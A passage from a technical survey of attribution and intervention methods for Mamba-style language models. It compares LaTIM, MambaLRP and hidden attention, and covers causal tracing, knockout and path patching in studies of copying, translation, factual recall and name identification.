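These two scores can disagree completely. Suppose an output has two entries and three tokens contribute (5, 0), (−4, 0) and (0, 1), for a total of (1, 1). The norms are 5, 4 and 1. Under ALTI, the first two tokens score zero, because subtracting either contribution leaves a vector larger than the output, and the third token gets the entire score. The norms are better for measuring what passed through the layer, while ALTI is better for measuring what the output resembles.

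ALTI-Logit measures how much each input token contributes to a particular prediction. For each layer, it takes the dot product of T_t(s) with the output vector of the predicted word, which gives that contribution's direct effect on the word's logit. Position s in a middle layer already holds information from other tokens, so the method uses the mixing proportions of the layers below to redistribute this effect among the original input tokens, then adds up the results over all layers. Of the three scores, only ALTI-Logit covers the whole model rather than one layer at a time.

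### Relevance that adds up

*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) uses layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with the model's score for its answer and passes it backwards, dividing each unit's relevance among that unit's inputs until it reaches the tokens. The total relevance must stay the same from layer to layer, a rule called conservation.

The simplest way to split the output by token is to multiply each input by its gradient. For a linear function with no constant term, these products add up to the output exactly. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found three parts of the Mamba block where the products don't add up to the output.

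For SiLU, the gradient times the input generally doesn't equal the output. At x = 1, the output is 0.73, but the gradient times the input is 0.93, because the gradient also reflects how the sigmoid changes with x. MambaLRP treats the sigmoid as a constant when computing the gradient, so the product equals the output, 0.73.

The selective scan violates conservation because its coefficients A_t, B_t and C_t depend on the input, which adds extra terms to the gradient. MambaLRP holds these coefficients constant, which turns the scan into the linear sum used in hidden attention.

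Mamba's block multiplies the scan's output by a gate, and both depend on the input. Gradient times input counts the product once for each factor, which doubles the relevance. MambaLRP instead assigns half the relevance to the scan's output and half to the gate. LaTIM freezes the gate and so assigns it no relevance. Because the gate at position t depends only on the block's input at t, MambaLRP's rule shifts relevance towards the current position.

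One marks these quantities as constants in the code and computes gradient times input as usual, with one forward and one backward pass. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues confirmed that the relevance then nearly adds up to the model's score. The difference comes from bias terms in the linear and convolution layers, which belong to no token.

Conservation alone proves little, since a method that gave the whole score to the first word of every text would also satisfy it. The better evidence comes from deletion. The researchers fine-tuned Mamba models to classify texts, ranked the words by relevance and removed them step by step, once from the most relevant down and once from the least relevant up. The score is the area between the two curves of the model's output, so a random ranking gets about zero. On film reviews with a 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba, MambaLRP scored 1.25. Hidden attention scored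 0.43, or 0.63 when weighted by gradients, and plain gradient times input scored −0.11. MambaLRP also came first on the other text sets and on images. (No code for hidden attention in language models was available, so Rezaei Jafari and colleagues wrote their own version of the methods they were competing with.)

### Copying a string

In the copying test, Pitorro and Treviso trained small Mamba models (13 million parameters, eight layers) to repeat a string of 50 tokens after a separator. If the model copies correctly, a map of output positions against source positions should show a diagonal line. They took each method's map from the layer where copying seemed to happen, layer 4 in Mamba-1 and layer 3 in Mamba-2, and measured how well its scores picked out the cells near the diagonal.

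AUC in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen cell in the expected pattern scores higher than a randomly chosen cell outside it, so random scores would give about 0.5. Average precision depends more on whether the highest scores fall in the pattern.

| Method | Mamba-1 AUC | Mamba-1 average precision | Mamba-2 AUC | Mamba-2 average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden attention | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
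| Hidden attention with gradients | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| MambaLRP | 0.40 | 0.22 | not defined | not defined |
| LaTIM, norm | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| LaTIM, ALTI | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| LaTIM, ALTI-Logit | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The norm score does very well on Mamba-2, but its advantage over hidden attention is slight on Mamba-1. Part of the gap may come from the convolution, which hidden attention leaves out.

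The task is also rather artificial. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) finds that ordinary language-model training does not reliably teach copying to several related recurrent designs, including Gated DeltaNet. Fine-tuning on copying, however, lets such a model reproduce long passages accurately. A map of a model trained only to copy may therefore be a poor guide to how a general-purpose model handles a repeated passage.

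### Lining up a translation

For translation, Pitorro and Treviso fine-tuned Mamba models of 130 and 370 million parameters and asked whether the attribution for each translated word pointed to the corresponding source word. The alignment error rate counts missing and wrong links, with zero for a perfect match. These are the rates on a set of German–English sentences with reference alignments:

| Method | Mamba-1 130M | Mamba-1 370M | Mamba-2 130M | Mamba-2 370M |
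|---|---|---|---|---|
| *All layers combined* | | | | |
| MambaLRP | 0.50 | 0.47 | not defined | not defined |
| LaTIM, ALTI-Logit | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| *Best single layer* | | | | |
| Hidden attention | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Hidden attention with gradients | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| LaTIM, norm | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| LaTIM, ALTI | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

LaTIM's norm score has the lowest error in three of the four columns, and hidden attention does badly in all four. But among the methods that combine all layers, MambaLRP beat LaTIM, and it did so again at both model sizes on two further sets, one German and one French. The margin on those sets was narrower (0.65 against 0.67 for the smaller model on German), and their reference alignments came from an automatic aligner, so the scores partly measure agreement with another model's output.

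Comparing the two halves of the table favors the single-layer figures, because they come from whichever layer did best, and the larger model has 48 layers. MambaLRP's score involves no such selection, yet it is within 0.04 of LaTIM's norm score on Mamba-1. An investigator with no reference alignment can't pick the best layer this way, so the whole-model figures are the relevant ones in practice, and MambaLRP does better on those.

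### How large the SiLU error is

LaTIM's pieces do not quite add up to the layer's true output. Pitorro and Treviso measured the average difference in a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 and found 0.21 in the first third of the layers, 0.45 in the middle third and 0.57 in the last. These are absolute differences, not percentages, and their growth with depth may partly reflect larger outputs in later layers.

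To remove the error, they continued training the model on roughly a billion tokens of web text while gradually replacing the SiLU after the convolution with the identity function, which leaves its input unchanged. The pieces then add up exactly. Translation quality fell only from 83.4 to 83.3 on a standard automatic measure. A version retrained with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, did worse on everything, with errors of 0.35 to 1.07.

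Someone designing a more traceable model could apparently drop this SiLU with little loss. The result is less useful for explaining an existing model, since the retrained network is a different one. Alignment error was 0.47 with the approximate decomposition and 0.46 with the exact one. Pitorro and Treviso take this as a sign that the approximation does not harm interpretation. It could equally mean that alignment error depends only on which tokens score highest and is insensitive to fairly large errors in the scores.

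### Passkeys and repeated words

The researchers also applied LaTIM to tasks that Mamba-2 often fails. In passkey retrieval, the prompt hides named numbers in filler text and then asks for one of them by name. With a single number in 1,024 tokens of text, models with 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters were right at least 99% of the time. Accuracy fell to 58–68% with two numbers and 28–60% with four.

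Always answering with the first number would be right 50% of the time with two numbers and 25% with four, so some of these models make little use of the name in the question. Consistent with this, the 1.4-billion-parameter model, when given two numbers, was right 81.7% of the time if the requested number came first and 43.6% if it came second.

In one failure, the prompt asked for the number belonging to "itchy-obligation", which was 5661907, but the 370-million-parameter model gave 4612365, which belonged to another name. LaTIM's map highlights both numbers, while hidden attention highlights words such as "determined" and "mentioned". LaTIM's map is much more sensible, and it suggests that the right number was still available but the model chose the wrong one. This is only one example, and testing that explanation would require changing one of the numbers or its trace in the state.

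In another task, the model must name the three most frequent made-up words in a passage. One word occurred 68 times, and its first few occurrences received much higher scores than the rest. Pitorro and Treviso suggest that this may be why the model miscounts. This is a reasonable guess, but a model could also keep a count by changing its state only slightly at each repetition.

### Does a clean diagonal show faithfulness?

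Pitorro and Treviso call the copying test a faithfulness evaluation. The name is defensible because the string is random, so the model can learn what token 17 was only from token 17 of the source. If the model copies correctly, the seventeenth copied token must depend on that source token, and a method that doesn't show this link has missed a real dependency.

The argument holds for the model as a whole, but the maps describe one layer. By layer 3 or 4, earlier layers may have moved the content of token 17 to position 18, and a faithful map of the layer would then lie off the diagonal. Something like this seems to happen, since the maps of both models showed patterns beside the diagonal. Pitorro and Treviso therefore counted the three central diagonals as correct. That is understandable, but it means they adjusted the answer key after seeing the output of the methods they were testing. A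 copying model also needs to keep its place in the string, for example by matching the last few tokens it has written against the source. The tokens it uses for this also affect the output, but the answer key leaves out any that lie outside the three central diagonals.

MambaLRP beat every rival when researchers deleted words and watched the output, but on the copying diagonal it scored 0.40, worse than guessing. The models and tasks were different, so these results don't clearly contradict each other. Still, if both tests measured faithfulness, the same method would be unlikely to come first on one and last on the other.

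The same doubt applies to translation. A model may choose an English verb because of a German noun three words away, and a faithful attribution would then disagree with the reference alignment. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) compared MambaLRP maps for image recognition with records of where people looked. On natural images, the two overlapped almost completely by one measure and had almost no correlation by another, so even the degree of agreement with a reference depends on the measure.

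The copying test gives stronger evidence against hidden attention than for LaTIM, because a method that misses an obvious dependence is probably unreliable, while one that finds it may still be wrong about subtler ones. Deletion tests come closer to measuring faithfulness because they change the input and measure the result, although a text with half its words missing is unlike anything the model saw in training. Researchers have also set hidden-attention entries to zero inside the model, which tests a link between tokens without removing words from the text.

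### The coefficients that stay fixed

Hidden attention, LaTIM and MambaLRP all fix the transition, write and read coefficients at their values from one run, so they leave out much of what makes Mamba selective.

In the passkey prompt, the correct answer would change if the question named the other passkey. One way the name can have this effect is through C_t, which determines what the layer reads from the state. LaTIM takes C_t as given, so it gives the name no credit for affecting what is read. The credit in that layer goes to the number, though the name can still receive credit for the content it contributed. Likewise, a token that erases an older item through a large step size gets no credit for the erasure, as in the three-token example with its decaying state.

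When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues let gradients flow through the coefficients and kept MambaLRP's other two repairs, the deletion score on film reviews fell from 1.98 to 0.58. Removing the gate's repair lowered it only to 1.72, and removing SiLU's only to 1.94. The large drop shows that the gradient is a poor guide to the coefficients' influence. It doesn't show that the influence is small, so it supports fixing the coefficients less than it seems to. A gradient describes an infinitesimal change, but deleting a word can move a step size from 0.1 to 2.

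Transformers raise the same issue, since attention weights also depend on the input. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) compares its own method with two forms of relevance propagation, CP-LRP, which holds the attention pattern fixed, and AttnLRP, which passes relevance through it. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) explains that AttnLRP divides the relevance of each product equally between the attention weight and the value it multiplies. MambaLRP uses the same even split at the gate but not in the scan. Lee and Millan Arias also define propagation rules for 47 basic tensor operations instead of whole layers, so that one program can handle Mamba without custom code. This removes much of the labour, but it doesn't settle which rule is right for a product, and their tests of faithfulness used other architectures.

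### RWKV and Gated DeltaNet

Other recurrent models also unroll into sums over tokens. Wolf and colleagues did this for RWKV, which divides each output by the sum of its weights. Before the gate rescales them, RWKV's hidden-attention weights are therefore positive and add up to one, unlike Mamba's. The newer RWKV-7 drops that normalisation. In the form given in *Cross-attention for State-based model RWKV-7* (2025), an early token's contribution is multiplied by a product of matrices, each a decay minus a term that erases along the current key.

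Gated DeltaNet has the same structure, and its SiLU would bring back LaTIM's approximation problem. Pitorro and Treviso mention DeltaNet as a possible extension. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) is more ambitious and lets the gates, keys and queries vary. Its motivating example is a passage that mentions both the playwright William Shakespeare and the composer William Walton. The phrase "the author of the play" determines which name the model needs, but an attribution that fixes the coefficients tends to credit the name and neglect the phrase.

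DeltaTrace compares two runs. One uses the original prompt. In the other, an end-of-text token replaces every context token under study. Both runs score the same stored response, and the method divides the difference in log-probability among the replaced tokens. Wherever two changing quantities multiply, it uses the average of the two runs:

Δ(ab) = ā Δb + b̄ Δa

where ā and b̄ are the averages and Δ is the original value minus the masked one.

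Suppose the state is 2 and the transition factor is 0.5 in the original run, while in the masked run the state is 1 and the factor is 0.9. Their product is 1.0 in the original run and 0.9 in the masked run, a difference of 0.1. To divide this difference, each change is multiplied by the other quantity's average across the two runs. The change in state contributes 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, and the change in the factor contributes 1.5 × (−0.4) = −0.6. If the factor were fixed at 0.5, the state would contribute 0.5 and the effect of forgetting would not appear. For the Gated DeltaNet recurrence, which chains many such products, Liang and colleagues do the calculation twice, swapping the roles of the two runs the second time, and average the results. The contributions can be negative, but they always add up to the measured difference.

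DeltaTrace was compared with FlashTrace, an earlier method for attributing long responses, on the hybrid model Qwen3.5-9B. A deletion test masked the highest-ranked tokens in 20 steps and recorded how quickly the response became less likely. The likelihood fell faster with DeltaTrace's rankings on nine of 13 tasks, but DeltaTrace did worse when the prompt asked for two, four or eight passkeys at once. On questions that require combining several facts, its top-ranked sentences, limited to 30% of the text, included every supporting fact in 95.8% of cases, compared with 58.3% for FlashTrace.

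These results are promising, but they do not show how much varying the coefficients helps. That would require a comparison with the same method using fixed coefficients, and a quarter of Qwen3.5's layers use attention in any case. The deletion test may also favour DeltaTrace, because it replaces words with the same end-of-text token that DeltaTrace uses for its second run. The shares add up to the effect of masking all the tokens together, so a token's share need not match the effect of masking that token alone. For example, if a document repeats a fact, the shares have to account for the effect of losing both copies at once.

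## Factual recall: cutting the link between two tokens

A language model that has learned who owns Beats Music continues the prompt "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". The answer isn't in the prompt, so the model has to retrieve it from its weights. This requires information about both the subject ("Beats Music") and the relation (ownership) to reach the last token ("by"), where the model makes its prediction.

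Researchers mapped the route information takes during factual recall in transformers before asking whether Mamba uses the same one. Causal tracing corrupts a run and then restores one internal value at a time. Knockout starts from a normal run and cuts the link between two tokens. Both methods measure how much an intervention changes the model's output, not what share of the information a route carries.

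### Causal tracing in Mamba and Pythia

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing for transformers. It takes three runs.

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt, and the researcher stores its internal values.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the subject's embeddings, which usually makes the model lose the answer.
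3. In the restored run, the subject stays corrupted, but the researcher resets one internal value, at one layer and one position, to what it was in the clean run.

The indirect effect of that value is the rise in the correct answer's probability from run 2 to run 3. In GPT-2 XL, corruption lowered this probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream only at layer 15 of the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward networks, while attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers look up facts about the subject, and that attention later carries the result to the prompt's last token.

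Mamba has no separate feed-forward networks, so it was unclear whether the same pattern would appear. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, traced 400 facts through Mamba-2.8b, which has 64 layers, and through Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size. Instead of adding noise, which can put a model into states it would never otherwise reach, they swapped the subject. For example, "Michael Jordan professionally played" became "Pelé professionally played", which changes the answer from basketball to soccer. They also rescaled the effect:

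indirect effect = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

A value of 1 means that the restored value brings back the whole answer.

Mamba showed the same two sites as the transformers. Up to about layer 46, restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token had a strong effect, while restoring it at the prompt's last token had almost none. After layer 46, the effect at the prompt's last token jumped to 1, a sharper switch than in Pythia.

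Mamba's components matched those of transformers less well. The output of Mamba's selective scan had a strong effect only at the last token, as attention does in transformers. In Pythia, the feed-forward outputs mattered at the subject but not at the end of the prompt. No part of the Mamba block behaved this way. The gate came closest, but its effect was weak.

Sharma and colleagues tested which component recalls the fact at the subject by restoring the residual stream there while holding one component at its corrupted values. Holding the block's whole output did the most damage, which they took as a sign that the output projection is especially important. The test can't show that, because holding the output also holds the contributions of the scan and the gate. They also subtracted the separate effects of the scan and the gate from the effect of the output and found a remainder. This would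 not be surprising, because the block multiplies the scan by the gate. If the corrupted values are 1 and 1 and the clean values are 2 and 3, restoring one of them raises the product by 1 or 2, while restoring both raises it by 5. Their editing experiments are better evidence. When they rewrote facts by changing a single weight matrix, changes to the output projection gave the best results overall, though edits to the two input projections also worked across a range of layers.

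Pythia isn't representative of all transformers, either. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) found the familiar pattern in GPT and Llama models, but in Qwen-based models, restoring early attention layers at the subject's last token helped more than restoring feed-forward layers.

### Blocking a token from everything after it

Causal tracing shows where restoring a value is enough to recover the answer, but not which link between tokens carried the information. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023) introduced attention knockout to find that link. The method sets the last token's attention score for an earlier token to minus infinity in several neighbouring layers at once, which makes the attention weight zero. In GPT-2 and GPT-J, cutting the last token off from the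 subject in the middle-upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Cutting it off from the rest of the prompt in earlier layers lowered it by 35% to 45%. According to the paper, the last token first receives information about the requested relation, then uses it to select the right fact from the subject's position.

Sharma and colleagues tried the equivalent in Mamba. They subtracted the earlier token's term in the unrolled scan from the scan's output at the later token. Mamba-2.8b could often still refer to the earlier token, both when copying and when recalling facts.

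The likely reason is the short convolution, which also puts some of "Music" into the writes at the next three positions. Because a SiLU follows the convolution, there is no unique way to remove these traces, as with LaTIM.

They therefore blocked each chosen token from all later tokens at once. They did this by replacing the token's input to the convolution with an average taken over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, for ten layers at a time, and tested it on 700 facts. Blocking the subject hurt recall in the earliest layers, where the model presumably pieces together names that span several tokens, and again in layers 43 to 48. The later range agrees with the causal traces, where the answer moves to the last token at about layer 46. Blocking the tokens outside the subject in the early-middle layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 50%.

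This intervention doesn't show whether information about the subject reaches the last token directly or through "is" and "owned", since it blocks that information from reaching those words too. It also changes the step sizes at the blocked position and the next three, which changes how much of the older state the model keeps.

### Cutting one link

Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) returned to cutting single links in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*. They computed each layer's hidden-attention matrix, zeroed the entry linking an earlier token to the last token, and let the model continue. The last token then reads the state as if the earlier token had never written to it, while every other position reads the state as usual. The earlier token's transition factor stays in place, so the cut doesn't restore anything that token erased from the state.

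They applied each cut to nine consecutive layers and moved this window through the model. The test used 672 facts from Meng and colleagues' CounterFact dataset, and every model in the main comparison answered all of them correctly. The models were Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and GPT-2 in several sizes, plus Falcon-Mamba, a 7-billion-parameter model that behaved much like Mamba-1. The table shows how the correct answer's probability changed when they cut the last token's link to each part of the prompt.

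| Link cut | Mamba-1 | Mamba-2 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | falls in late-intermediate layers | falls in late-intermediate layers | falls in late-intermediate layers |
| Relation | falls in later layers, then rises sharply | falls in later layers, then rises sharply | falls most in the earliest layers |
| First token | little change | little change | falls strongly |
| Last token itself | falls in later layers, then rises to nearly 1 | no strong dependence | little change |

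The subject result is the best supported, because it held for every model family and size tested, including the Llama 3 and Mistral transformers that Endy and colleagues added as a check. The critical layers lie at roughly 70% of the model's depth. For Mamba-2.8b, this agrees with the layers Sharma and colleagues found using a different intervention and different facts.

The differences between Mamba and GPT-2 are harder to interpret because the same cut has different effects in the two architectures. GPT-2's attention weights must sum to one, so removing one token increases the weight of the others. Suppose the last token gives weight 0.6 to the first token, 0.3 to the subject and 0.1 to itself. Without the first token, the other two weights become 0.75 and 0.25, so the subject's weight is two and a half times as large as before. In Mamba, they would stay at 0.3 and 0.1. Transformers often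 give the first token a very large weight whatever its content, a pattern known as an attention sink. Some of the damage to GPT-2 may therefore come from this rescaling rather than from losing information carried by the first token.

The first position may still matter in Mamba, despite the small effect there. Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, report that hidden attention in Falcon-Mamba-7B concentrates increasingly on the first token with depth, until that token dominates the later layers. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, found Mamba channels whose step size responds strongly to the marker at the start of a text. Switching these channels off in a 130-million-parameter Mamba-1 raised the loss on the next eight tokens by 3.76 nats more than switching off the same number of other channels. This difference is equivalent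 to dividing the correct token's probability by about 43.

These results are compatible with the knockout result because a large hidden-attention weight need not mean a large contribution, and because Jiang and Zhang disabled whole channels and measured the damage right after the marker. Endy and colleagues showed only that, on short factual prompts, Mamba's last token does not need its direct link to the first.

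### A cut that helps

In Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba, cutting the last token's link to itself in the final layers raised the probability of the correct answer. In Mamba-1, the probability rose to nearly 1 regardless of its starting value, and cutting the link in the last layer alone was enough to cause this increase. Endy and colleagues call the result surprising and don't explain it.

All 672 prompts are ones where the correct answer was already the model's top choice, so the result doesn't show that the link makes the model forget facts. Cutting the link could produce the same result by making the model more confident in its top choice, right or wrong. The last layer may use this link to spread probability over several plausible continuations, since "owned by" could also lead to "the" or "a". Repeating the cut on prompts that the model gets wrong would test this idea. If the probability of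 the wrong answer also rises to nearly 1, the link affects confidence and has little to do with recall.

### Slow and fast channels

Mamba's channels differ in how quickly their state decays. Endy and colleagues used this difference to test which channels carry information about the subject to the last token. They ranked the channels in each layer by a learned decay parameter, then called the slowest-decaying third context-dependent and the fastest-decaying third context-independent. They cut the link from the subject to the last token in one group at a time, a method they call feature knockout.

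Cutting only the slow channels had almost the full effect of cutting all of them, while cutting only the fast ones had little or no effect. This was true in Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Falcon-Mamba.

This is partly expected from the arithmetic, since a fast channel keeps little of the subject by the last token, so cutting its link changes almost nothing. The ranking also ignores the step size, so a channel ranked as slow can still lose information quickly. The result is still useful, because an investigator can start with a third of the channels, chosen from the weights alone. For the links from the relation, the first token or the last token, cutting either group of channels gave similar results.

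### What gets past the cut

In "Beats Music is owned by", if each word is one token, the convolution at "by" covers "Music", "is", "owned" and "by". The last token therefore receives part of the subject directly in every layer, and zeroing the hidden-attention entry for "Music" doesn't block this route. The route may be important, since *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) found that Mamba models trained on a simple recall task link each key to its value through the short convolution rather than the scan.

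The convolution could also explain a disagreement between the two studies of Mamba. Sharma and colleagues blocked the words outside the subject in both the convolution and the scan, and found that this harms recall when done in the early-middle layers. Endy and colleagues cut only the scan's link to the last token, and found that Mamba depends on the relation only in later layers. The relation words often stand just before the last token, where the convolution can reach them, so the relation may arrive early in Mamba too, through the convolution. If so, Mamba differs from GPT-2 in which component carries the relation, not in when it arrives. Cutting the convolution and the scan together would settle this.

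Information can also leave the subject before the cut. If an earlier layer has copied it to "owned", the last token can still read it from there. Geva and colleagues acknowledged this leakage in their original method and blocked several layers at once because of it.

Wide windows can also mislead, because a large effect may come from many layers that each contribute little. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts through a model that fills in masked words instead of predicting the next one. Restoring ten layers at a time suggested an important late site, but single layers there had almost no effect, and the peak was the sum of many small, redundant contributions. Endy and colleagues repeated their knockout with windows of one to 15 layers. Smaller windows gave weaker effects, but the critical layers for the subject stayed in the same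 place. So the location looks reliable, while the size of the drop depends on the window. In the smallest Mamba, a nine-layer window covers 37.5% of the model, so a large drop is weak evidence about any particular layer.

A model may also be able to recall a fact by a second route. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for small sets of layers that are enough to recall a fact in two transformers, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For about 80% of facts they found a second set that also worked, although they could not tell whether the models use it in normal runs. In a 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2, Jiang and Zhang selected 254 heads by their response to the start-of-text marker. Switching off another set, which shared only 13 of those heads, did at least as much damage.

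A knockout that lowers performance is much more informative than one that has no effect. Cutting the link from the subject to the last token lowers Mamba's performance, which shows that the last token uses that link. When a cut in early layers, or for the first token, causes no drop, it shows only that the model can work without that link while its other routes stay open.

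## Names and repeated patterns: patching the state at one position

A knockout can show that the last token depends on information from an earlier one, but not what that information is. To identify it, a researcher can leave the link in place and change what passes along it. If the model starts answering "Ben" when given a state computed from a prompt about Ben, that state carried the name. In 2024, two groups used this approach to study how Mamba picks a name out of a sentence and how it continues a repeated pattern. Both found that a token's content can enter the state one position after the token.

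### Patching along chosen routes

The researcher needs a clean and a corrupted prompt of the same length that differ in a word or two and have different answers. While the model reads the clean prompt, the researcher patches in the recurrent state from the corrupted one at a single layer and position. This changes the layer's output at later positions, which changes the inputs to the layers above and therefore their recurrent states too. A drop in the correct answer's score shows that the patched state mattered, but not which of these routes carried the effect.

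Path patching limits the routes. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, do this in three passes.

1. Run the clean prompt and store all the internal values.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and store the state at the chosen layer and position.
3. Run the clean prompt again with the corrupted state in place. Recompute only the values on the allowed routes, and hold everything else at its value from the first pass.

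Suppose the patch's effect can travel only along routes that avoid the states of other layers. If the researcher patches layer 17's state just before the last token, layer 17's output at that token changes, and the layers above can process the change there but can't receive it through their own states. The resulting effect is layer 17's direct contribution. A layer that works by feeding another layer's state would look unimportant in this test, so a small effect doesn't rule a layer out.

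Researchers often measure the effect by the logit difference d, the score of the clean prompt's answer minus the score of the corrupted prompt's answer. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso rescale it as Sharma and colleagues rescaled probabilities, so that 1 corresponds to the clean prompt and 0 to the corrupted one. If d is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted one and 2 after the patch, the normalized logit difference is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75. The patch therefore had a quarter of the effect of changing the prompt. Accuracy would not change, because the right name still has the higher score.

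### Which layer moves the names

In indirect object identification, the model reads a prompt such as "When Anna, Ben and Clara arrived at the station, Clara and Anna gave a book to" and should continue with "Ben", the only name that appears once. The 370-million-parameter Mamba completes about 96% of such prompts correctly. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso made the corrupted prompts by changing names so that a different answer became correct.

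They first patched each layer's input at one position at a time. The largest effects were in layers 0 and 39 of the 48 (numbered from 0), and deleting whole layers identified the same two. But a layer can matter without moving information between tokens, because it may only process each token separately, so they designed a second test that removes what they call token cross-talk.

The scan gets its input from the convolution, so feeding the convolution the corrupted prompt's values at every position stops the layer from moving information specific to the clean prompt between tokens. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso started with all 48 layers corrupted this way. They restored the layer that raised accuracy most, then the next, and stopped when accuracy reached about 90%.

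They repeated the search for each combination of sentence template and type of corruption. Layers 39 and 15 were in every final set, and layer 39 always came first. Layer 0 was absent from 82% of the sets, so it seems mostly to prepare each token in place. (All the names were single tokens, so the task gave layer 0 no reason to join the parts of a name.)

The test removes only the information that differs between the two prompts. If a layer carries the information that the sentence lists three people, it still does so when it receives the corrupted values, so the test won't detect that information.

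Replacing layer 39's state had an effect from one token after the changed name until the end of the prompt, while replacing the layer's output had an effect only at the last token. Layer 39 therefore stores the names as they appear and outputs the answer at the last token, where the model has to produce it.

### One token late

An earlier layer might already have copied each name to the next position, or layer 39's own convolution could cause the one-token delay. The convolution's output at each position is a sum with one term for each position it covers, so the researchers could patch the terms separately. If an earlier layer had moved the name, the term for the current position would have mattered. Instead, the term for the previous position mattered, so the shift happens in layer 39.

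In the example, "Ben" enters layer 39's state at "and", and "Anna" enters it at the comma. When a name has several tokens, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's similarity plots suggest that it enters the state one position after its first token, though this evidence is only correlational.

In practice, this model's convolution reaches back only two tokens, because the filter's weight for the most distant position is always zero. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso suspect a bug in the training code.

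They next tried to write a different name into the state. For each name in each of the five places where a name can appear in the prompt, they averaged the scan's input one token after the name over 50 to 100 prompts. Then they subtracted the average for the name in the prompt from the input and added the average for another name. This changed the model's preferred answer to the intended name more than 95% of the time. Replacing the input with the other name's average worked less well, perhaps because it also erased whatever else the input held.

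The averages for the first three places were interchangeable, but those for the fourth and fifth, where a name occurs for the second time, were much less compatible with them. So the input to layer 39's scan differs between a first and a second mention. The layer's own convolution can't account for this difference because it reaches back only two tokens, so an earlier layer must supply the information. Layer 15 is the obvious candidate, but the experiments don't show what it does.

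### Estimating thousands of patches at once

Since each layer adds its output to the residual stream, a researcher can change only the part of layer 39's input that comes from layer 15, by subtracting layer 15's clean output and adding layer 15's corrupted output. Each such connection is called an edge. With the embedding and the final output included, a 48-layer model has 1,225 edges, or 24,500 if each position in a 20-token prompt counts separately. Testing every edge in a separate run would take a long time.

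Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects from gradients. For the edge from layer i to layer j, the estimate is

(corrupted output of i − clean output of i) · (gradient of the logit difference with respect to the input of j)

A gradient is accurate only for small changes, so Ensign and Garriga-Alonso averaged it over several partial patches, ranging from no change to the full patch. They then ranked the edges and kept the fewest needed to preserve 85% accuracy.

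In the resulting graph, layers 41 to 47 receive nothing directly from the embeddings of the names, which makes sense if layer 39 has already brought the answer to the last token. When the researchers removed all of layer 39's outgoing edges except those at the last token, accuracy fell only from 85.2% to 83.8%. They could not explain many of the graph's connections among earlier layers, and they did not work out how the later layers turn the last token's vector into a name.

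### The second A

Language models tend to continue a sequence of the form "A B ... A" with B, even if the tokens are random. This behaviour is called induction. In a transformer, one attention head copies information about A to the position of B. When A occurs again, a second head attends to that position and retrieves B.

Wang and colleagues looked for the equivalent in a 130-million-parameter Mamba with 24 layers. They corrupted the prompts by replacing B with a different token. They then patched the state just before the second A, one layer at a time, while blocking information from passing through other layers' states.

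Patching layer 17 lowered B's logit by 8.1 to 10.2, depending on the distance between the two As. Patching layer 20 lowered it by 0.7 to 2.0, and patching layer 12 lowered it by about 2 at the two longest distances. The drop from patching layer 17 was about as large at 128 tokens as at eight, so the state kept the pair over that distance with little sign of fading.

They then worked backwards through layer 17 to find where B had entered its state. The table shows the range of changes in B's logit across five distances between 8 and 128 tokens.

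| Value replaced in layer 17 | At the first A | At the first B | One token after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan input, from a prompt with a different B | 0.0 | 0.0 | −9.1 to −16.8 |
| Convolution input, from a prompt with a different B | 0.0 | −9.1 to −15.2 | −0.1 to 0.3 |
| Convolution input, from a prompt with a different A | −8.3 to −11.4 | −1.5 to 0.7 | 0.0 to 0.2 |

Before the convolution, the information about A and B is still at their own positions. After it, the relevant information is one token after B, where the layer can write A and B into the state together. The model then retrieves B at the second A. Wang and colleagues found the same delay in this smaller model in an early look at the name task.

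The scan input at a position determines both the write and the transition factor there. This patch would therefore also reveal an effect that worked by erasing information from the state, which a knockout of a single link would miss.

The sizes of the drops are rough. At a distance of 32 tokens, replacing one scan input caused a drop of 16.8, while replacing the entire state caused a drop of 8.7. Each experiment used newly generated prompts, which may account for some of the gap. The position of the effect is much more reliable, since it was the same at every distance.

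### Does recall depend on the convolution?

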